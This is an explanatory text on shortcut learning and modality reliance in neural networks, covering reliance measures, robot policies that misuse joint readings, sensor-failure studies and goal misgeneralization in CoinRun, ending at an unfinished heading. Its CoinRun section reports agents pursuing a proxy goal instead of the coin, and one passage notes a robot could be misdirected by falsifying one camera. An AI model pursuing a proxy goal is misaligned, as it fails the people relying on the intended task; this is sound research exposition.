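Part of what makes an input easy is already present in a network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They then trained a linear classifier to read each property from the upper layers of a network that still had its random starting weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

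Next they trained networks on images in which two of the properties predicted the label perfectly. Colour beat shape and shape beat texture, in the same order as before training. The losing property was sometimes harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, so training had partly erased it. An engineer could therefore get a cheap forecast of the winner by testing what an untrained copy of the network already makes readable. (This measures what a network represents, which is not always what it uses.)

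Networks can also rely more on an easy input than on a more accurate one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits held a clue that a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 held a clue that required an exclusive-or (XOR) operation, which no linear layer can compute. The hard clue matched the label 90% of the time. They varied the accuracy of the easy clue and tested the networks on data in which only one clue was informative. The networks relied more on the easy clue even when it was right only 80% of the time.

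In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named two properties that affect which input a network relies on: *predictivity*, how reliably the input indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily the network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden numbers and made one more available by multiplying it by a constant. When both were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When the larger one was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, networks still relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

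Size also mattered in images. A network that classified images by the colours of a circle and a square relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against misleading backgrounds. A robot may similarly rely more on an object that fills much of its camera image, whether or not the object matters for the task.

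Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for the direction of this bias. Let a be the factor that scales a feature, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling, which increases with predictivity. A wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

μ is 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time, so the less accurate feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, including a polynomial in place of the exact ReLU formula, and the rule doesn't predict how strong the bias will be.

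By the same measure, linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature, and those that Hermann and colleagues trained had almost none. The two features here make partly separate errors, so one weighting is best, and a linear model can reach it whatever the features' scale. The half-volume channel, which supplied only 20% of a linear model's output, was an exact copy of the other channel. With exact copies, infinitely many weightings are equally good, and scale determines which one the model learns.

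### Learned first but worth less

If the labels are +1 and −1, the product aμ is the covariance between the feature and the label. Covariance with the target also determined which channel a linear network with separate branches learned first. Covariance is a poor guide to how useful a channel is, because it combines how well the channel predicts the target (the correlation) with how widely the channel's values spread.

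Zhang, Latham and Saxe worked out when this misleads training. Suppose that each channel is a single number, with positive covariance S with the target and standard deviation σ. The network learns A first, although A alone would remove less error than B alone, when

$$1<\frac{S_A}{S_B}<\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}.$$

The left inequality puts A first. The right one makes A the less useful channel, because the error a channel can remove by itself is proportional to S²/σ². Putting the less useful channel first is called *superficial modality preference*.

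For example, let the target be A + 5B, where A and B are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Their covariances with the target are 9 and 5, a ratio of 1.8, which lies between 1 and 3. The network learns A first, though A accounts for only 9 of the target's 34 units of variance and B for the other 25. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a small trained network, whose loss fell less when it learned the first channel than when it learned the second.

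Rescaling both channels to the same standard deviation makes the right-hand side 1, so the condition can no longer hold. Rescaling is easy with two numbers but harder with camera images, because the parts that vary most may not be the useful ones. With enough data, the preference is temporary, as it is for other partly redundant channels.

### When more data changes the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine complexity and predictive power in a single quantity. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a model and whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels from the model's predictions. For N examples, its expected length in bits is

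$$L+N\,c,$$

where L is the length of the model and c is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple feature has a small L, and an accurate one has a small c. If the complex feature is more accurate, it gives the shorter description once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}}-c_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose a model based on colour takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to encode per label, while a model based on shape takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.2. Above 15,000 examples, the shape model needs fewer bits in total, so it wins. But if the two features are equally accurate, the more complex one always needs more bits, however many examples there are. So collecting more demonstrations of the same kind won't make a network switch to the harder of two redundant channels.

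Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high. Colour was easier to learn than the digit's shape but less reliable. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large. In a second set-up, a small watermark carried additional information, but using it required learning many separate patterns. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermark. More data can therefore also move a network away from the feature its designers want, which here is shape, because the watermarks would be useless in a new setting.

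The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the formula implies, networks abandoned colour sooner when it was noisier and took up the watermarks later when there were more patterns to learn. To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time and added up their excess error before they learned it. The account therefore predicts which feature wins from how quickly networks learn each one separately, but it doesn't explain those speeds. The networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point.

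Hermann and Lampinen trained their bit-string networks on only 256 examples. With more data, the networks might have switched to the harder clue. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could also make the switch happen earlier, because a pretrained network already contains part of the complex model, which lowers L.

### When several inputs survive

The clearest case for keeping two channels is *independent noise*. In the linear theory, a network whose sensors make separate random errors eventually learns to use both, but this can take a long time. Take the half-volume example, with A = s and B = 0.5s, and add independent noise to both channels. If A's noise has variance v, the formula for the two learning times gives

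$$\frac{t_B}{t_A}=2+\frac{1}{v}.$$

The more accurate the first sensor is, the longer the network ignores the second. The network takes 6 times as long to learn B as to learn A when v = 0.25, and 102 times as long when v = 0.01.

Independent variation alone doesn't ensure that a network keeps several inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied data whose inputs vary independently within each class. One input separates the classes with a single threshold, and the others need a more complicated boundary. They proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer learns to depend only on the single-threshold input, however many others there are, provided that training converges and some technical conditions hold. The independent variation doesn't help because the single-threshold input is always enough to identify the class, so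 there are no errors for the other inputs to correct.

This suggests including training cases where the winning channel fails, though the experimental evidence for doing so is mixed. In the coloured-digit experiments, the switch to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable. But Shah and colleagues made their linear number uninformative on 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab numbers still allowed 100%. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and randomising the linear number reduced them to chance. Their accuracy on the training data was 98.4% to 99.9%. They had evidently memorised most of the cases where the linear number failed without learning the slabs, which would have predicted all of them correctly.

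The compression account may explain this. An uninformative example takes one extra bit to encode, so the failures add an average of 0.1 bits per example. Using the slabs would shorten the total description only if there were at least ten training examples for every bit they add to the model. The networks had enough examples to learn the slabs when the linear number was absent, but may have had too few for the slabs to displace it.

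The proof supporting *early fusion* covers only linear networks. Shah and colleagues' networks also used early fusion, since the digit and the photograph were parts of one image and the 250 numbers all entered the same first layer, yet the networks still used only one input. Early fusion may protect a channel that is merely quieter than its duplicate, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to protect one that is harder to decode.

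A network can also keep using a harder input if it settles the label for a group of examples where the easier input doesn't. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows this in an experiment on synthetic images that again joined digits to photographs. A one always appeared with a car or a cat, and the other digit with a truck or a dog. The label was the object in the photograph, so the digit was redundant given the photograph. The network learned to use both, with the digit narrowing the label to two options and the photograph deciding between them. When Du made the digit determine the label instead, the network largely ignored the photographs.

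The network used both inputs, but it could not correct one with the other. When Du tested it on new combinations of digits and photographs, it labelled 99% of the dogs paired with a one as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on photographs alone. It still told animals from vehicles 96.8% of the time, so it was using the photographs, but it followed the digit over the photograph when identifying which animal or vehicle was shown.

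## How to tell which input an agent is using

If a robot's two cameras always agree on which of two bins holds a toy, its test score can't show whether it uses one camera or both, however many trials it completes. To find out, an experimenter has to make the cameras disagree or look inside the network.

A model can even score higher than others while using a channel less. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) compared three models that answer questions about pictures in *Perceptual Score*. The most accurate, CSS, relied on the pictures least. It answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly, and its accuracy fell only to 82.5% when the researchers replaced each picture with a random one. Its extra training examples had changed the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers, which brought its guesses closer to the mix in the test set. When Gat and colleagues trained another model on the same mix of answers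 as CSS, without altering any picture or question, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost equal to CSS's 57.9%.

### Removing a channel

The most direct test is to replace one input, usually with a black image or zeros, and measure how far performance falls. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) applied this test to a robot policy on a benchmark that disturbs the scene camera. Blacking out the scene camera lowered the policy's success rate from 80.5% to 66.6%, while blacking out the wrist camera lowered it to 0.2%. Much of the policy's apparent robustness to scene-camera changes therefore came from its use of the wrist camera.

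Removing an input can change an agent's behavior because the agent loses information or because what replaces the input is unfamiliar. A policy trained with working cameras has never received a black image, so it may respond erratically to one even if it doesn't use what that camera normally shows.

The result also depends on what replaces the input. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared black images with frozen ones, which look normal but are out of date. In simulation, a policy's success rate fell from 95.3% to 23.3% with a black scene camera image and to 2.7% with a frozen one. On a real robot, it succeeded in nine of ten trials with the black image and five of ten with the frozen one. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) found that removal did more damage than false content. Masking the wrist camera lowered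 success by 56.2 percentage points, while shifting the target by 10 cm in the wrist view lowered it by 33.3. The drop in success from removing an input is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the damage that false content would do.

The result also depends on when the input is lost. For the policy that Suh and colleagues tested, a wrist camera that was black from the start cut success to 21.3%, but one that went black after the gripper had closed cut it only to 77.3%. With depth sensors, how missing readings are marked matters too. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026), the policy receives a mask that marks which depth readings are missing. When the mask marked every pixel as valid, measured reliance on depth was 23 to 34 points higher, depending on the image encoder.

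Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, avoided blank inputs. They studied networks with one branch per channel, which exchange information at several layers. To cut branch A off from channel B, they replaced the features arriving from B with their average over the training data. The *conditional utilisation rate* of B given A is the fraction of accuracy that branch A then loses:

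$$u(B\mid A)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(f_A)-\mathrm{Acc}(f'_A)}{\mathrm{Acc}(f_A)},$$

where f_A is branch A's output with information from B, and f′_A is its output without it. In a network that recognised hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour images and 0.01 for colour given depth, so the network relied almost entirely on depth. The measure requires separate branches. It would also be zero in both directions for a network in which each branch had fully learned the task, so a low rate alone doesn't establish that the network ignores a channel.

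### Shuffling a channel between examples

Shuffling a channel between test examples, as Shah and colleagues did with their digits and photographs, avoids blank inputs, although the new combination of channels may still look strange. The *perceptual score* of Gat and colleagues turns the result into a number:

$$P(B)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(A,B)-\mathrm{Acc}(A,\tilde B)}{Z},$$

where B̃ is the shuffled channel. Z is either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer. The choice can reverse a ranking. Shuffling the pictures cost one model, LXMERT, 32.5 points of its 69.0% accuracy, and cost another, LMH, 26.4 points of its 54.3%. The most common answer is right 31.4% of the time. Relative to the room for improvement, LXMERT uses the pictures more (47% against 39%), but relative to each model's own accuracy, LMH is slightly ahead (49% against 47%).

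A random replacement for an input sometimes indicates the same answer as the original. *SHAPE* (2022) recommends scoring these replacements separately from those that indicate a different answer, because the effects of the two kinds can cancel out.

Shuffling several channels together can hide a drop in one channel's contribution when another displaces it. *Merit* (2026), on decoding a listener's attention, gives an invented example in which brain recordings alone contribute 0.40 to a decoder's performance. Adding eye movements raises the joint contribution to 0.55 but lowers the brain recordings' share to 0.20, and shuffling both channels together would show only the rise.

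Any score based on accuracy misses an input that the model uses badly. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, replacing the picture often leaves the answer wrong, so the measured reliance is zero. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out another problem with models that judge whether a picture matches a sentence. If the two don't match, a random picture won't match either, so a model that compares them carefully still answers correctly, and the score misses its reliance on the picture. They think using accuracy helps explain why a shuffling study found that such models rely more on text, while a removal study found that they rely more on images. The two studies had only one model in common.

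### Swapping one channel

In a single-channel swap, the tester makes one channel report a different, plausible fact and records which channel the agent follows. The results can contradict those from removing a channel, as in these invented figures for a robot that must always choose one of two bins.

| Test | Correct bin, out of 100 trials | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras normal | 96 | – |
| Head camera black | 61 | 35 |
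| Wrist camera black | 66 | 30 |
| Head camera shows the toy in the wrong bin | 2 | 94 |
| Wrist camera shows the toy in the wrong bin | 95 | 1 |

The swaps show that the policy follows the head camera almost every time, even though removal suggests that it relies about equally on both cameras. The black wrist image was harmful because it was unfamiliar, not because the policy needed the wrist camera to locate the toy. Someone who wanted to misdirect this robot would need to falsify only the head camera's image.

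For a set of N conflicts, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, define the *modality selection rate* of a channel m as

$$\mathrm{MSR}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=\mathrm{opt}(m)\big],$$

the share of cases in which the model's answer ŷ is the option that m supports. They gave ten models 1,000 examples in which a sentence, an image and a sound each pointed to a different answer. Eight models chose the image's answer more than half the time, and none chose the sound's answer in more than 21% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%.

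A model that seems to prefer one channel may instead be responding to the form of the evidence. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that images in tests with conflicting inputs are usually photographs, while text is always a claim. When they replaced the photographs with images of a written sentence, one model followed the image in 12.7% of cases, down from 49.7%. Given images of sentences and spoken statements, and allowed to answer freely, the same model declined to take a side in 60.1% of cases. It either pointed out the conflict or reported all three channels without a conclusion. A multiple-choice test would have recorded a preference in those cases.

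A swap can also confirm that an agent never learned to use a cue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a robot policy trained on images that each contained a painted square whose colour perfectly identified the task. At test time, removing the square or recolouring it to match the instructed task changed no result by more than 5 points, which indicates that the policy hardly used the square.

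### Keeping one channel and dividing the credit

Another test hides all channels except one and records what the agent can still do. This shows whether the agent can use that channel, but not whether it uses it when the others are present. Training a new model on one channel instead measures what the data contain. Using a dataset about social situations, Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, without the video or the question, and it reached 68.7% accuracy. The dataset's own baseline model reached 64.8% with all three channels.

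Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine results from every subset of channels. Let v be the agent's performance with a given subset intact. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use a version with a separate term for the interaction between two channels:

$$\Phi_A=v(A)-v(\varnothing),\qquad \Phi_B=v(B)-v(\varnothing),$$

$$\Phi_{AB}=v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing).$$

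The ordinary Shapley value gives each channel its own term plus half the interaction. This discards important information when channels are redundant. Suppose three policies all choose the right bin every time with both cameras and half the time with neither.

| Policy | v(A) | v(B) | Φ_A | Φ_B | Φ_AB | Ordinary Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works from either camera | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 25 and 25 |
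| Collapsed onto A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 and 0 |
| Needs both cameras | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | +50 | 25 and 25 |

The ordinary values detect collapse, but they are identical for a policy that works with either camera alone and a policy that needs both. The sign of the interaction distinguishes these two policies.

Parcalabescu and Frank apply Shapley values to a model's output rather than its accuracy, so that wrong answers count too. They found that some models rely more on text and others more on images.

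All Shapley methods have the replacement problem, because they have to substitute something for a missing channel. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) got different attributions from two reference values, even with the same way of filling in missing channels. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted channels instead of removing them, and text had the highest Shapley value in all nine of its models, including Gemini 2.5. But in the test by Yan and colleagues, both Gemini 2.5 models followed the image in most conflicts. The tasks differed, so neither result refutes the other, but one supports saying that Gemini relies on text and the other that it relies on images.

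One way to check a measure of reliance is to try it on models whose reliance is known. Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers to report either a digit in an image or an independent number in a text. Their method looks for small edits to the inputs that change the prediction. It identified the dominant channel, image or text, for every input they evaluated.

### Attention weights and gradients

Some methods only inspect the network. A transformer divides its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), and components called *attention heads* compute weights that determine how much each token draws from the others. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) takes the last token, where the model produces its answer, and adds up its weights on all the image tokens or all the text tokens.

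This sum misses information that travels indirectly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how image content affects a model's safety verdicts. At least 92% of the image's effect remained when the last token was blocked from attending to any image token, but only 24–56% remained when the text after the image was blocked instead. The image information had moved into the text tokens and reached the last token through them.

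Blocking a route can also mislead when channels are redundant. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) predicts that such blocks will have little effect in highly redundant tasks, because the same information can travel by other routes.

Gradient attribution calculates how much the output would change if each input number changed very slightly. But when a network is confident, the gradient can be tiny even for an input that determines its output. For example, a policy might choose the left bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10s)), where s is 1 if the camera shows the toy on the left and −1 if it shows the toy on the right. At s = 1 the gradient is only 0.00045, yet changing s to −1 takes the probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Gradients also depend on units, so a gradient per unit of pixel brightness isn't comparable with one per degree of joint angle. Parcalabescu and Frank add that small,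 deliberate changes to an input can make gradient-based explanations misleading.

### Decodable and used

The linear classifiers that Hermann and Lampinen trained to read colour, shape and texture from a network's internal activations are *linear probes*, and a fact that a probe can read is *decodable*. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards. Training the same probe on random labels shows whether it is merely memorising. Erasing the direction that the probe reads, then measuring the network's performance again, tests whether the network uses that information. The second safeguard is needed because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, as *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) also warns.

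Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed how wide the gap between encoding an input and using it can be. They gave ten image-and-text models altered pictures, such as a blue banana, and asked about the colour. Some answers were "yellow". Yet probes on early layers recovered the true attribute almost equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Researchers have reported similar gaps in software agents (the "Perception-Fusion Gap") and in robots whose activations still encode an instruction they ignore.

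Probes can also predict which channel a model will follow, though this evidence is only correlational. Yan and colleagues trained probes to do this and found that the preference emerges in the middle and late layers, while Piao and colleagues could decode it in early layers.

*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations affect a network's output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other and records whether the output changes. The result depends heavily on where the activations are copied. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a normal picture into the run with the altered one, patching the last token flipped 0–1% of answers, while patching every token at a chosen layer flipped 60–84%. Replacing a whole layer is close to rerunning the model on the normal picture, so a high flip rate is unsurprising.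 Patching only the image tokens was more informative, because it produced at least 70% of the full effect in every model they patched, and nearly all of it in most.

### Arbitration heads

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Beyond Modality Preference* to find the components that settle conflicts between an image and a text. Their main test set contains 2,000 conflicts. In one, a photograph shows a man running, while the text says he is standing with a clipboard. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 85% of questions correctly with the image alone. Adding a text that agreed with the image raised this to about 95%, and adding a conflicting text lowered it to between 30% and 47%.

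The models could therefore read the images, but another input dominated when it conflicted with them. This dominance also depended on image quality. Heavy blur reduced one model's accuracy with the image alone from 85.4% to 65.1%, but reduced how often it followed the image in a conflict from 47.3% to 3.2%. A swap test with clean images would be a poor guide to that model's behaviour in fog.

To find the responsible heads, Pan and colleagues measured the model's preference in each conflict as

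$$\Delta=\log p(y_{\text{image}})-\log p(y_{\text{text}}),$$

where the two y's are the answers that the image and the text support. They then replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the image alone, and separately with its output from a run on the text alone. A head scored highly only if the first patch moved Δ towards the image and the second moved it towards the text. Ten examples were enough to choose the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads, which they call *arbitration heads*.

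They next steered these heads by raising their attention to one channel and lowering it to the other, with no retraining.

| Model | Follows image, unsteered | Follows text, unsteered | Follows image when steered to it | Follows text when steered to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 42.2% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 55.3% | 59.8% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% | 54.6% | 61.0% | 84.5% |
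| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 56.8% | 51.7% | 86.0% |

The choice of heads mattered. On Qwen3-VL-8B, steering 30 random heads towards the image left the rate at 47.5%, and steering random heads from the same layers as the arbitration heads raised it only to 54.8%. Steering every head gave 77.1%, slightly less than steering the 30 arbitration heads. Telling the model to answer from the image gave 61.1%. Steering the same arbitration heads also worked on three other sets of conflicts, though on one set the models still gave the image's answer only 27–47% of the time when steered towards it.

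The intervention adds up to 30 to the attention scores of one channel and subtracts the same amount from the other, before an exponential turns the scores into weights. For the top head, this multiplies the ratio between the channels' weights by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so the other channel contributes almost nothing to that head's output. Such a strong intervention shows that a few heads can control which channel the agent follows, but not that they normally weigh the evidence well.

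Steering also requires someone to specify which channel to trust. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that if this is known and the channels conflict, discarding the other channel is a strong alternative. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85.4% from the image alone, against 79.5% with steering. Steering makes more sense when conflicts are rare, because the model can still benefit from both channels when they agree. For that case, they compared the model's image-only and text-only answers and steered harder when these differed. At the chosen threshold, this check recognised 83% of conflicts and 74% of agreements, but it requires extra single-channel runs.

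## What robots and game-playing agents do with several sources

A robot arm usually has two ways to judge where its hand is relative to a table. Its cameras show the table, and its joint readings give the hand's position, which is enough if the table never moves. Policies trained on both often rely on the joint readings, and they fail when someone changes the table's height.

### Joint readings and cameras

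Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared robot policies with and without *proprioception*, the readings of a robot's own joint angles or hand position, in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* They fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on five real tasks: putting a pen in a holder, lifting a bottle off a step, putting a lid on a teacup, folding a shirt, and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. The first three tasks had 300 demonstrations each, and the last two had 10,000. The table in the first three tasks was always 80 cm high, and objects stayed within a small area.

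Under the training conditions, the joint readings made almost no difference, and every policy succeeded in at least 90% of trials. The researchers then changed the table height to 72 or 90 cm, or moved the target object sideways by 5 or 10 cm. For the shirt, they moved the robot's arms by 15 cm instead. Each task's score is the average of two sets of 30 trials. Removing the joint readings raised success from 0% to 85% at new heights, averaged over the first three tasks, and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions, averaged over all five.

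A further test on the pen task shows that the joint readings caused the failures. Given accurate readings, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials with the table at 80 cm but in none of the 60 at the other two heights. Zhao and colleagues then altered the reported hand height by the difference in table height, so that a hand just above the 90 cm table gave the same reading as one just above the 80 cm table. Given these false readings, the policy succeeded in all 60 trials, even though the cameras provided no new information. The researchers conclude that such policies memorise the training paths and tie them to absolute positions.

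The policy must still have used its cameras to find the pen. The pen's position varied during training, and the robot could hardly have picked it up 30 times out of 30 without them. The holder and the table stayed fixed, so the joint readings were enough to locate them, and the policy apparently relied on those readings alone to do so.

More varied demonstrations helped little. The researchers collected 30 demonstrations at each table height from 75 to 84 cm, so the hand's height no longer determined its distance from the table. The policy with joint readings still succeeded only 11.7% of the time at 72 and 90 cm, compared with 98.3% for a policy without them. Adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the height reading during training worked better, with a success rate of 63.3%.

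Removing the joint readings works only under two conditions, one of which is that the policy outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current position, such as "3 cm down". Policies that output absolute positions or changes in joint angles succeeded in every trial under the training conditions but in none at new heights or positions. A given change in joint angles moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture, which the policy no longer receives.

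The cameras also have to show everything that matters for the task. These are the results for the pen task without joint readings:

| Cameras | Success at new heights | Success at new horizontal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

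The last row shows that the overhead camera was causing failures. With the table at 100 cm, the policy failed every time with that camera and succeeded every time without it. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so their images near the pen holder look much the same at any table height, but the overhead image changes. Removing one channel that the policy relied on too much had exposed its reliance on another, the overhead camera.

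Two other policy designs, ACT and Diffusion Policy, showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to VLAs. But without joint readings, a policy may need more training when the background changes, and an idle arm on a two-armed robot sometimes moved unexpectedly when its camera view changed.

### Colour images and point clouds

A colour image and a point cloud (a set of 3D points on visible surfaces) also overlap, since both show where objects are. In *DIPOLE*, Tang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that robot policies trained on both end up relying on whichever is easier to fit. As evidence, they report that their policy does no better than the best single-input policy unless they randomly hide one of the inputs during training.

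Their results for closing a box support this only in part. The researchers varied the materials, table position and camera angle at three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, the policy trained without hiding inputs succeeded 70% of the time, close to the 73% of a policy trained on point clouds alone. At the hardest level it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 82% for point clouds alone and 42% for colour images alone, so it must have gained something from combining them. Even matching the best single-input policy wouldn't prove collapse. Settling the question would take a swap test.

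### Driving with three sensors

In 2017, Liu and colleagues ran an early experiment on redundancy in reinforcement learning, training policies to drive a simulated racing car on a track with no other cars. The policies received physical measurements such as speed and track position, 19 laser distances, and a front-view colour image. Each source was informative enough to train a policy on it alone. The sources overlapped only partly, because the combined policy received one image at a time, and a single image doesn't show speed.

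The ordinary combined policy did poorly when the researchers blocked some of its sensors, and its performance fell sharply whenever it lost the images. Different sets of sensors also produced very different activity in its last hidden layer, even when they described the same stretch of road. The policy had apparently not learned a common representation of the car's situation that it could form from any of the sensors.

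However, the size of the drop is hard to interpret. In their test of random sensor failures, Liu and colleagues scaled up the features from the working sensors to compensate for the missing ones. The images supplied 87.9% of the features, so under their formula, losing them would multiply the remaining features by about eight. The ordinary policy had never received such large inputs, and the scaling may have caused some of its failures.

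The gradients also ranked the sensors differently from the blocking tests. The ordinary policies' steering and acceleration were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as sensitive to small changes in the physical and laser inputs as to small changes in the images, but losing the images reduced performance the most. Small changes and complete removal test different kinds of dependence, so neither result alone establishes which sensor the policies relied on.

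A frequently quoted result of this work, a performance drop of about 50% in noise, comes from a different system, in which a controller chose between three policies, each trained on a single sensor. The exact drop was 51.7%, but it is weak evidence of what a network does when it learns from several sensors together.

### Later work on sensor failure

Later studies tested harder failures. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), up to five of a simulated car's sensors fail without warning to the agent. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), the researchers silenced the audio of one agent in a cooperating group for half of the steps. A model that joined the channels succeeded 30.9% of the time. When a model also kept a running estimate of the situation, its success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. The paper attributes this to memory, because the agent can estimate where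 the target is from earlier observations. Past observations can therefore serve as another redundant source, at least while the situation changes slowly.

A policy trained with many sensors may not work well with only a few. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes policies that control the shape of a plasma using 114 sensors. One policy trained with about 10% of them hidden at any time and rarely received fewer than about 80. It controlled the plasma badly with a small subset, even when that subset included the sensors that mattered most to it. Policies trained with at least half of the sensors hidden performed best when given fewer than all 114, probably because the least important sensors acted as noise.

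Other work on sensor failure doesn't involve redundancy. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained robots to cross a maze in which some areas blacked out the camera or added noise to the laser scanner. Each policy used only one of these sensors, so it couldn't switch to the other.

### The coin at the end of the level

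CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

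The result is stable. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved or jumped to the right. The researchers suggest the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When it missed a coin, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall instead of turning back.

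During training, the coin and the right-hand end each showed where the reward was. They can therefore be read as two redundant signals of the goal, one of which the agent learned to ignore. This reading fits part of the evidence, but it needs two qualifications.

Both signals in CoinRun came through one channel, the image, so it can show which of two cues an agent learns, but not whether the agent would ignore a second sensor.

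The other is that the reward was always to the right, so the agent didn't need any signal to know which way to go. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. If it had learned to look for the wall instead of the coin, it should have stopped there. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions had apparently learned to go right, without relying on the coin or the wall as a sign of the goal.

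The two-signal interpretation fits another part of the network better. These agents also contain a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The time until the reward did vary during training, and both the coin and the wall indicated it. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to use one of two redundant cues and largely ignored the other.

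Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze. The agent couldn't rely on position, but colour and shape were redundant, since either one identified the goal. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to pass the line to reach the gem. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image classifiers tend to learn colour before shape.

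Even a few exceptions during training can prevent the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Agents trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the task, so the 2% figure is a poor guide for a robot.

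### Cues for calling tools

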